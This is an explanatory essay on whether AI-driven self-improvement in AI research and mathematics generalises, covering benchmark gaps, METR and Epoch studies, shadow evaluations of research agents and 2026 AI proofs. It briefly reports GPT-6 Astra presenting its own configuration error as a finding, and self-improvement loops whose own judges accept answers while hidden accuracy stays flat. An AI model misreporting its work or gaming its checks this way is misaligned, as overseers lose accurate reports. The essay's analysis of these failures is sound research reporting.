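The essay's analysis gives a small reason to doubt that the real world is entirely deep. The weighted combination of benchmarks that best explained the differences between models accounted for about half of the variation and had a positive weight for every benchmark. The next most important combination had positive weights for computer use and negative weights for vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the author immediately recognised it as a description of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. This is weak evidence at most, because the second combination was only borderline significant.

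### Equal scores and unequal work

Current models show the same unevenness. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in autumn 2026, scores 166 on the index, compared with about 150 for GPT-5. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports separate scores of 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scores lower overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167. Epoch estimates that the best models have recently gained about 14 points a year, so Astra's six-point lead in mathematics over software engineering corresponds to only about five months of progress.

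The differences are larger within AI research itself. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks in which they monitored the training of a model, but at 25% of those that required code for running finished models, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian-language report. "Skill at AI research" may therefore be a collection of skills that improve at different speeds. However, OpenAI's employees chose the tasks, and they may have given the agents harder examples of one kind than of another.

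Epoch AI has also tested models on its own work, including data analysis, graphic design and research planning. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged each result by the standards they would apply to an employee. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over, so Hong and colleagues count 65% as a failure.

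The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on those that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Even with many examples of Epoch's graphic style, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

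In the November round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that these two newer models performed differently on Epoch's work despite having nearly the same index score. Astra again averaged 65%, while Fable averaged 17 points higher. No model met the employee standard on any task.

If the tasks and grading were comparable in both rounds, Astra's lack of progress is as informative as the gap. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's own results, in which the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than the old one on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. That gain apparently did not carry over to the work of a small research organisation. OpenAI's results also put Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on the same benchmark, whereas Epoch ranked Fable higher.

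*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including biology, law and AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

Epoch's study is a limited test of transfer. It covers a few kinds of work at one organisation, and a large difference on one or two of them could produce most of the 17-point gap. It also doesn't show what either model trained on, so Fable might have done better because Anthropic had bought data on similar work. But it does show that two models can tie on an index built from dozens of benchmarks and still differ widely on real tasks. A rising index is therefore weak evidence that AI is improving equally at everything people might want it to do.

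### What would settle the dispute

Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether its scores rise with general capability. If they did, models would be improving at something nobody had trained them to do. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell what counts as unusual. The choice of benchmark could also be distorted because benchmarks that the best models fail attract more attention than those they do well on.

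An AI company could avoid the first problem because it knows what its models trained on. It could train one copy of a leading model only on AI research, train a second on bookkeeping and planning laboratory experiments, and leave a third unchanged. Professionals would grade the work of all three without knowing which copy had produced it. Suppose direct training raised the bookkeeping score by 20 points. If training on AI research raised it by 15, three quarters of the gain would have carried over, and Yudkowsky's view would look much stronger. Hanson's view would look much stronger if training on AI research raised the score by only one point.

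Repeating the experiment with models of several sizes would be even more useful. If the share grew from one quarter as the models got larger, that would suggest that self-improvement may start narrow and soon become broad. If it stayed the same or shrank, that would support the scenario in which narrow capability improves faster than the rest.

None of these experiments measures transfer of method. To measure it, the company could take the learning algorithms that its AI researchers invent over a year, apply each one to subjects missing from the model's earlier training, and count how many examples or attempts the model needs to reach a fixed standard. If each new algorithm halved that number in tax law and laboratory work as well as in code, progress in AI research would be spreading even if no skill transferred directly. If the number fell only in code and mathematics, Reed would be right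 to expect slow progress elsewhere. The test would be expensive because people would have to grade the work that the two sides disagree about most, which no program can score.

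## Can AI do open-ended AI research, or only raise a measured score?

AI must be skilled at AI research before that skill can spread to other fields. Some of the work, such as making a training program run faster, can be scored automatically. But researchers also have to choose a question, decide what evidence would answer it, and recognise when an approach has failed, and no program can score those judgments immediately. AI systems already beat skilled researchers at some of the automatically scored work. It is less clear whether they can make the judgments, or whether the self-improvement loop requires them to.

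### Research with a score

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The weak model's own performance, F, served as the floor. The ceiling, C, was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the strong model reached a performance of P after learning from the weak one, the agents' score was

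(P − F) / (C − F).

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between floor and ceiling in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.

Anthropic calls this open-ended research because the agents designed every experiment themselves. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) classes the same project as automatically checkable because a program could score each attempt. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so the method was less useful than its high score suggested.

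In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents had reduced ten faults, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers but, as in the earlier project, the agents were working on faults that people already knew how to measure.

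AI also helps people with such work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave each participant eight hours to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

### Behind the doubling at Anthropic

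METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that progress has doubled in speed across a whole company, rather than on one script. METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data, including test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

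*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR also cautions that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It treats the staff's claim to be 12 times as productive as very weak evidence, because the claim came from quick polls and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

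Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's own team. METR saw no shortage of algorithms, chips or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

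METR found that most of the help came from AI assisting people rather than working alone, though it saw signs that independent contributions would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a response from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who notes METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. The doubling therefore suggests that AI can speed up research a good deal while people still make the main choices, but it is little evidence of what would happen if AI made them.

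### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI's evidence comes from a single score. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. OpenAI then tests the model on text that it left out of the training data. Over N tokens, the log-perplexity, or loss, is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

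OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* tests models on the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to this record of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

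OpenAI attributes the acceleration, which may look like the start of a self-improvement loop, mostly to long-term research and investment in computing and less to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation in which AI gave no help. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of computing power to spare. The record fits this explanation fairly well. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so some of the recent progress may be catching up.

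OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4. If the newer tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and unless OpenAI corrected for this, the change may have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the later acceleration look sharper.

Other measures show no such jump. Techkoll's Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note from 5 December on why the loss breaks its old trend while the Epoch index doesn't. The note's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. The loss measures only how well a model predicts the next token, while a benchmark score also depends on how the model uses thousands of tokens of reasoning. So even among scored measures, one can accelerate sevenfold while another changes much less.

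### Six days and an unpublished question

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test AI on research that no program could score. One way is to submit AI-written papers to a conference without telling the reviewers. AI systems have had papers accepted this way, but conference reviews are unreliable. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones accepted.

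They therefore tried what they call a shadow evaluation. An AI agent receives the central question of a good unpublished paper, so it can't look up the answer, and the paper's authors grade its attempt. The researchers used two papers, one about the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them, and the other about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike the data it was prepared for.

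Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, more money for chips, and full web access. It could start other agents to help and ask several AI tools to review its drafts. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the paper on personas a 2 and the paper on tables a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, and the agents gave up attractive claims that the results contradicted.

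The agents ran into trouble when those first ideas failed. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent studying tables considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, after small tests on artificially altered data. It spent the remaining days arguing that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors who graded it, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

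The two agents had their own AI helpers review their work, and the helpers never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started again with a new approach. Each finished with more than half of its model credit unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found a more realistic dataset but otherwise made most of the same mistakes. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

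The study covered only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The graders had also spent months on their own answers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper, so they couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped lead the study, expect AI to change the economy over decades, and the paper discloses that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the logs, which don't depend on the grading, show that the agents stopped exploring early and misjudged their budgets.

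The models tested are a more serious limitation. Anthropic had restricted Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues could not test it properly. Several stronger models have also come out since. The newer models that Epoch AI tried on its own work in the autumn still did worse on tasks that required judgment, but none of those tasks was a six-day research project.

### Choosing between ideas

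The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations made many of the same criticisms as the human experts. If AI is better at judging research than at doing it, companies could train research agents on those judgments. But the agents' own AI reviewers saw only bad papers, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. These reviewers also buried the most damaging criticisms among minor ones.

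*TASTE*, published by Baig, Joren and Benton in August 2026, tests judgment more directly by asking models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance, and two others scored close to chance.

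With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20. The best model was therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and the apparent decline since August may be luck. The human estimate of 77% is far above that range. These results are at least good evidence that rapid gains in coding and mathematics have not brought equally rapid gains in choosing research proposals.

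Anthropic's evidence on smaller decisions is more favourable to AI. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher took a detour, such as following a false lead about why a training run kept crashing. Claude models saw the session up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude that knew how the session ended compared the proposal with what the researcher did. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's proposal better in 51% of cases in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64% in April 2026.

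Anthropic had chosen moments when the person did badly, which made it easier for a model to do better. On another 127 moments when the person's choice was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If the 64% and 20% rates held in ordinary work, at least 68% of the researcher's decisions would have to be detours for a model to beat the researcher more than half the time. The models could still be useful if people can recognise which suggestions are better. The improvement from 51% to 64% also suggests that AI companies can improve models' judgment about the next step, though this is a much smaller skill than choosing what to study for six months.

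### What published systems have demonstrated

Most published work on self-improving AI uses tasks that have a score. In their survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues rank the signals a system can use to judge whether it has improved, from formal proof checkers, the most reliable, to the model's own opinion of its work, the least. Researchers have demonstrated stronger improvement where the signal is better. But even a perfect checker cannot choose what is worth checking, and Chen and colleagues treat that choice as a separate problem that comes first.

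*System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of 45 recent systems improved themselves against a target that a machine could check, such as a test suite or an answer key. In 53 of the 55 improvement loops it counted, success meant passing a test, working in a simulation or reproducing a known result. The count more than doubled in August 2026, but none of the 33 new loops was in a subject where judging success requires laboratory work or expert opinion. Companies may have private systems that go further, which studies of published work would miss.

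A higher score does not prove that a system has become better at improving itself. Suppose a system tries 100 useless changes, and chance moves each test score by about one point in either direction. The best of the 100 will look about 2.5 points better than it is, and a loop that always keeps the highest score will record this as progress. Retesting that change on tasks not used in the selection would reveal the mistake.

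*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) checked how often researchers take such precautions. Of 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, 60% reported results on tasks not used for selection. Only 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results. The most relevant test for an intelligence explosion compares what an early and a late version of the improvement procedure produce when each is given the same starting system and budget. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, only four ran this test.

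They also describe cases where a system scored well without achieving its goal. In one, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while its accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. In another, a robot's new skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task they were for.

### Whether acceleration needs open-ended judgment

AI could still speed up AI research without good judgment about what to study. Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. Between them, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, and fix it. If people put a few per cent of the effort into choosing directions and Claude did the rest, each person could direct far more work.

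In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking that research might accelerate substantially before AI could fully automate it. Six months later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for such an acceleration, although those models were still mainly assistants.

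The amount of code engineers produce can be a misleading measure of this acceleration. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has examined what this implies for research if work other than coding is the bottleneck. If each piece of code needs a fixed amount of planning and review, and those took half of an engineer's time before AI, faster coding could at most double the amount of code. An eightfold increase would be possible only if coding had taken at least seven eighths of the time. More likely, much of the extra code is for work that nobody would have bothered with before, such as testing weaker ideas. Anthropic says that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain, and that human code review has become a new bottleneck.

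The need for people to choose research directions would also limit the acceleration eventually. By Amdahl's law, if choosing directions took 5% of the effort and people couldn't do it any faster, research could become at most 20 times as productive. A self-sustaining loop might need research productivity to rise by about 15% with each point on the Epoch index. Starting with no help from AI, productivity would reach the limit after about 21 points, or a year and a half at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The loop would then stall unless AI also took over some of the choosing. A twentyfold acceleration would still be enormous, and the limit would be higher if AI could help people choose faster.

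Better optimisation can also partly replace better judgment when chips are scarce. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 1,000 experiments a month, and one in 50 leads to an improvement, which gives 20 improvements. An AI that writes the code instantly adds nothing if the chips are already busy. An AI that halves the computing each experiment needs raises the total to 40 without choosing experiments any better, which is the same gain as doubling the success rate. AI may achieve these savings before it gets better at choosing experiments, because the work can be checked. But the savings shrink as the waste disappears, and they may speed up progress only for a while. Choosing better experiments could then matter more.

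Some of the most valuable ideas in AI research may also be easier to judge than the questions in the shadow evaluations. A new pretraining method can be highly original, and researchers can still tell from the loss whether it works. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote the post on perplexity, thinks AI could produce a great many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He reasons that researchers in the field have often missed simple insights for years, and that OpenAI's models have already begun to find such insights in mathematics. He acknowledges that pretraining research depends more on experiments, which can cost far more than checking a proof.

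## Mathematics

A computer can check a proof line by line, without a laboratory, patients or a factory, because all the evidence for a theorem is in the proof itself. This makes mathematics the open-ended goal closest to a checkable task, and AI solved several of its most famous problems in 2026. But mathematicians also choose which statements to prove, invent the concepts needed to express them, and explain the results to one another.

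The best-known AI proofs of 2026 rely on Lean, a programming language that Microsoft developed in the early 2010s. A small part of it, the kernel, checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

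Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what people intended. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone typed "odd numbers" instead of "primes", Lean would accept a trivial proof, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. People still have to compare the formal statement with the original problem, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out.

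### The proof-checking loop

Training starts with problems stated in Lean. The model writes many attempts at each proof, and Lean checks whether each attempt is correct. Training then makes the model more likely to write proofs like the correct ones, and the improved model moves on to harder problems. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trained in roughly this way and reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

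Fast, automatic checking lets a model learn from very rare successes. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a certain theorem on each attempt, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one proof in 300 attempts. Lean can identify the three or so attempts that work, so a person doesn't have to read all 300.

The problems have to get harder because a model learns little from a problem it always solves. But if a problem is so hard that none of the model's proofs pass Lean's check, the model earns no reward and learns nothing. Trainers can make such a problem useful by first asking for an easier version, such as the same result in two dimensions instead of three.

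A checker also helps a model after training. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes an agent, built by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, in which a language model proposes proof strategies and Lean verifies the steps. The agent solved nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős.

AI reviewers are less reliable than formal checkers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports on OSVerify, an AI system that reviews ordinary written proofs. OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal review had missed all of these mistakes, though the preprints' main conclusions survived. In another case, OSVerify found an error in a proof and GPT-6 Pro repaired it. Three further AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found a second error that invalidated the proof. A model trained on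 such reviewers' approval would sometimes learn to write convincing mistakes.

### From small improvements to the Riemann hypothesis

In April, AI's record in research mathematics was still modest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, had slightly improved the best known solutions to 23 of 67 problems. In May, OpenAI settled Erdős's fairly well-known question about distances between points. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

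On 8 September, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem for the first time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven problems. This one concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI proved that a flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed at a point, when a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and exchanged almost 5 million messages. Another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars.

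The agents built on a strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who stacked infinitely many well-behaved flows so that the combination blew up. The force needed to produce the combined flow was too rough to meet the prize rules, but the agents found a way to keep it smooth. OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, had used AI to solve a prize problem. So people had supplied the problem, a promising strategy and a hint that success was close. Buckmaster has suggested that OpenAI also benefited from work he and Alpöge did with OpenAI's models, which the company denies.

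The run is a rare example of thousands of agents dividing up one hard problem. Trammell considers dividing up problems a possible limit on automated research. The run doesn't show how much the extra agents contributed, because no smaller team tried the same problem under the same conditions. The nearest comparison is the easier version of the problem for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. That version took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours.

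On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger result in which the fluid blows up with no outside force. Tao (2026) outlines the method in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A computer builds an approximate flow that repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then turns this into an exact solution. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu also proved the corresponding result for the Euler equations. Both proofs used AI heavily and have Lean versions.

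OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, took much longer to formalise. According to company dates reprinted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), its models wrote the proof on 9 September but did not finish the Lean version until 16 October. The proof shows that the pure form of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, and continues a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the physicist Edward Witten, who believes that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the work was held up mainly by a shortage of skilled labour, which AI companies can supply by running more copies of their models.

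OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October and formalised the proof the next day, according to the Ukrainian report *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (РБК-Україна, 2026). The conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, implies that waves cannot stay extremely focused for long. Mathematicians had proved it for two dimensions in 2019, and the new proof covers every dimension.

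The Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of these problems, dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, gives an example. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and Gauss's method of estimating the number gives about 78,627, an error of 129. The hypothesis keeps the error small however far one counts. It guarantees that for primes up to any x above 2,657, the error is less than

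√x × ln x / (8π).

At a million, this limit is about 550.

Alpöge released his proof, found with an internal version of Claude, on 20 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes at length from his letter, which traces the work from an OpenAI result of 6 October to the finished argument on 16 November. Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he chose a richer setting in which they might work again. The argument is based on Stepanov's proof of a similar statement about functions. That proof depends on how many times a function vanishes at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating it with a chain of "theta lifts", an existing technique for turning functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. For primes up to X, the chain has about √X links, or about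 1,000 for primes up to a million.

Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Claude had therefore made an important decision about how to approach a problem, the kind of judgment that agents lacked in the shadow evaluations of AI research. Claude may have done better here because Lean could eventually confirm whether the approach worked. Alpöge also guided the search, so the proof doesn't show that Claude could have found the approach alone.

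### How long checking takes

Lean experts certified the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. A Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), includes their joint statement in full. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs checked the proof. Two other programs confirmed that the theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Experts had already examined that statement.

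Yang–Mills took longer because people first had to decide whether the Lean version described the right problem. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October, and a committee of five physicists said it was satisfied on 10 November. The difference suggests that once proofs are automatic, much of the remaining work is agreeing on definitions. This work will be greatest in new areas of mathematics, which have no library of vetted statements.

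Physics has many questions with definite answers but no proof checker. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which a leading expert could do in a day or less. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3. Several had looked wrong until the researchers found mistakes in the human solutions. Once a model is better than the people who wrote an answer key, training on that key can therefore hold the model back by penalising correct answers where the key is wrong.

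### What was still open

P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It was still open on 3 December. In late November, after a run of AI results in the field, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof that P and NP differ was not far off. Lance Fortnow, who also expects them to differ, sees no good approach and doubts that people or machines will find a proof in his lifetime.

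AI has already overturned a related belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said roughly that some of these problems take a number of steps that grows exponentially with their size n. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports OpenAI's proof that the hypothesis is false. That doesn't make these problems easy. An algorithm that needed 2^√n steps would refute the hypothesis, but with n = 10,000 it would still take 2^100 steps, far more than any computer could perform.

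Witten makes an argument like Fortnow's about the other half of the Yang–Mills prize problem, the "mass gap", which requires proving that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. He thinks a solution is far off because there is no earlier programme like Balaban's to build on. Peter Woit, in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, disputes that OpenAI has solved half of the problem. He thinks the rest will require new ideas and sees few of them.

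The lack of a known approach is a reasonable ground for doubt, but it was a poor guide to when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved. In August, Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the problem was no closer to a solution. In October, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that a proof might come in 2050, but it came 35 days later. Aaronson's optimism looks more reasonable after that forecasting error, though one surprise is little evidence of how hard a different problem is.

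### Choosing problems and inventing concepts

The famous AI proofs of 2026 all answered questions that people had already asked. Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist quoted in Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, thinks the Yang–Mills proof shows that AI can carry out long technical arguments when the goal is fixed. To develop a theory of quantum gravity, someone would first have to choose the right physical principles, and no program can check that choice line by line.

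Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, divide this difficulty into a "vocabulary gap" and a "verifier gap". The vocabulary gap is the difficulty of inventing useful new concepts instead of recombining old ones. In their account, a concept must first save more space than it takes up:

length of its definition + total length of solutions using it < total length of solutions without it.

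In an invented example, a definition takes 50 lines and shortens each proof from 30 lines to 10. With two proofs, the total rises from 60 lines to 70, so the concept isn't worth introducing. With 20 proofs, it falls from 600 to 250. Cao and Yang also require the concept to bring at least one previously unreachable solution within the limits of the search.

The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging a concept before anyone knows what it will be good for. A program could count the lines a new concept saves in today's proofs, but not in proofs of questions that nobody can yet ask. Even a good idea may at first look worse than the one it would replace. Introducing his interview *Terence Tao*, Patel notes that Copernicus's model of the planets made less accurate predictions than the older Earth-centred one. A system rewarded only for accuracy would have rejected Copernicus's model.

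Cao and Yang wrote in July that no current system could expand its own vocabulary in this open-ended way. The evidence since then is mixed. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) sorts OpenAI's October results into new devices, new criteria and combinations of existing methods. One technique it counts as new is for the ionization conjecture, which concerns how many extra electrons an atom can hold. The technique treats the electrons as if someone had made blurred observations of their positions. A construction that makes a fluid carry out any computation instead combines three existing ideas.

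The Riemann proof is a harder test because mathematicians expected a proof to require new mathematics or unexpected connections, which Tao said in March was partly why they prized the problem. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the mathematician Jonathan Keating found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker version, but thought at first glance that the full proof was very different. AI can evidently invent new techniques while working on a problem it has been given. It may take years to find out whether mathematicians reuse any of them widely enough for them to become concepts that reshape a field.

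Choosing a question may be easier to automate than inventing a concept. During its failed attempt in August, Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function satisfy the hypothesis, up from the previous bound of 41.6%, although Anthropic had not asked for this result. An AI can find such intermediate questions while pursuing a larger goal, but someone still has to choose that goal.

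### Results that nobody understands

Tao ranked the three results of 20 November by how well people had "digested" them. The Euler proof ranked first because mathematicians could read it, and the Riemann proof last because it existed only as code. One team has since cut the Riemann code from 17 million lines to about 76,000, according to Datta. A program can guide such work because Lean checks that each shorter version proves the same theorem. But a short proof may still be hard to understand, and no program measures whether a mathematician has learned something from it.

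Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. James Maynard of Oxford said he was "super excited" about the Riemann proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Brian Conrad criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof he did not fully understand. The economist Filipe Campante argues in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less* that people need to understand results to use them, so experts who can explain AI's work may become more valuable. This argument is convincing while people are using the results, but an AI could build on a proof that no person understands, as long as it can find the relevant parts.

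STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, submissions are public and named, and an author must explain each paper in a video. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The conference still received 1,665 submissions, about twice the number in each of the previous two years. The rules are experimental, but they show that proofs have become so plentiful that the organisers are rationing reviewers' attention.

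### Whether better mathematics makes better AI

Mathematics can drive self-improvement only if its gains reach AI research. The theorems have contributed little so far. Blowup in an idealised fluid has no immediate practical use, and the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show how to train a model. The failure of the Exponential Time Hypothesis could eventually lead to faster algorithms.

Yudkowsky is more concerned about the methods. After the Riemann proof, he argued that these methods should make AI very good at anything people can test, including making better AI. The spread of GRPO, a training method first used for mathematics, to code and other subjects gives this some support. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* likewise says that the skills behind the proof may resemble those needed to improve AI models, but adds that nobody knows.

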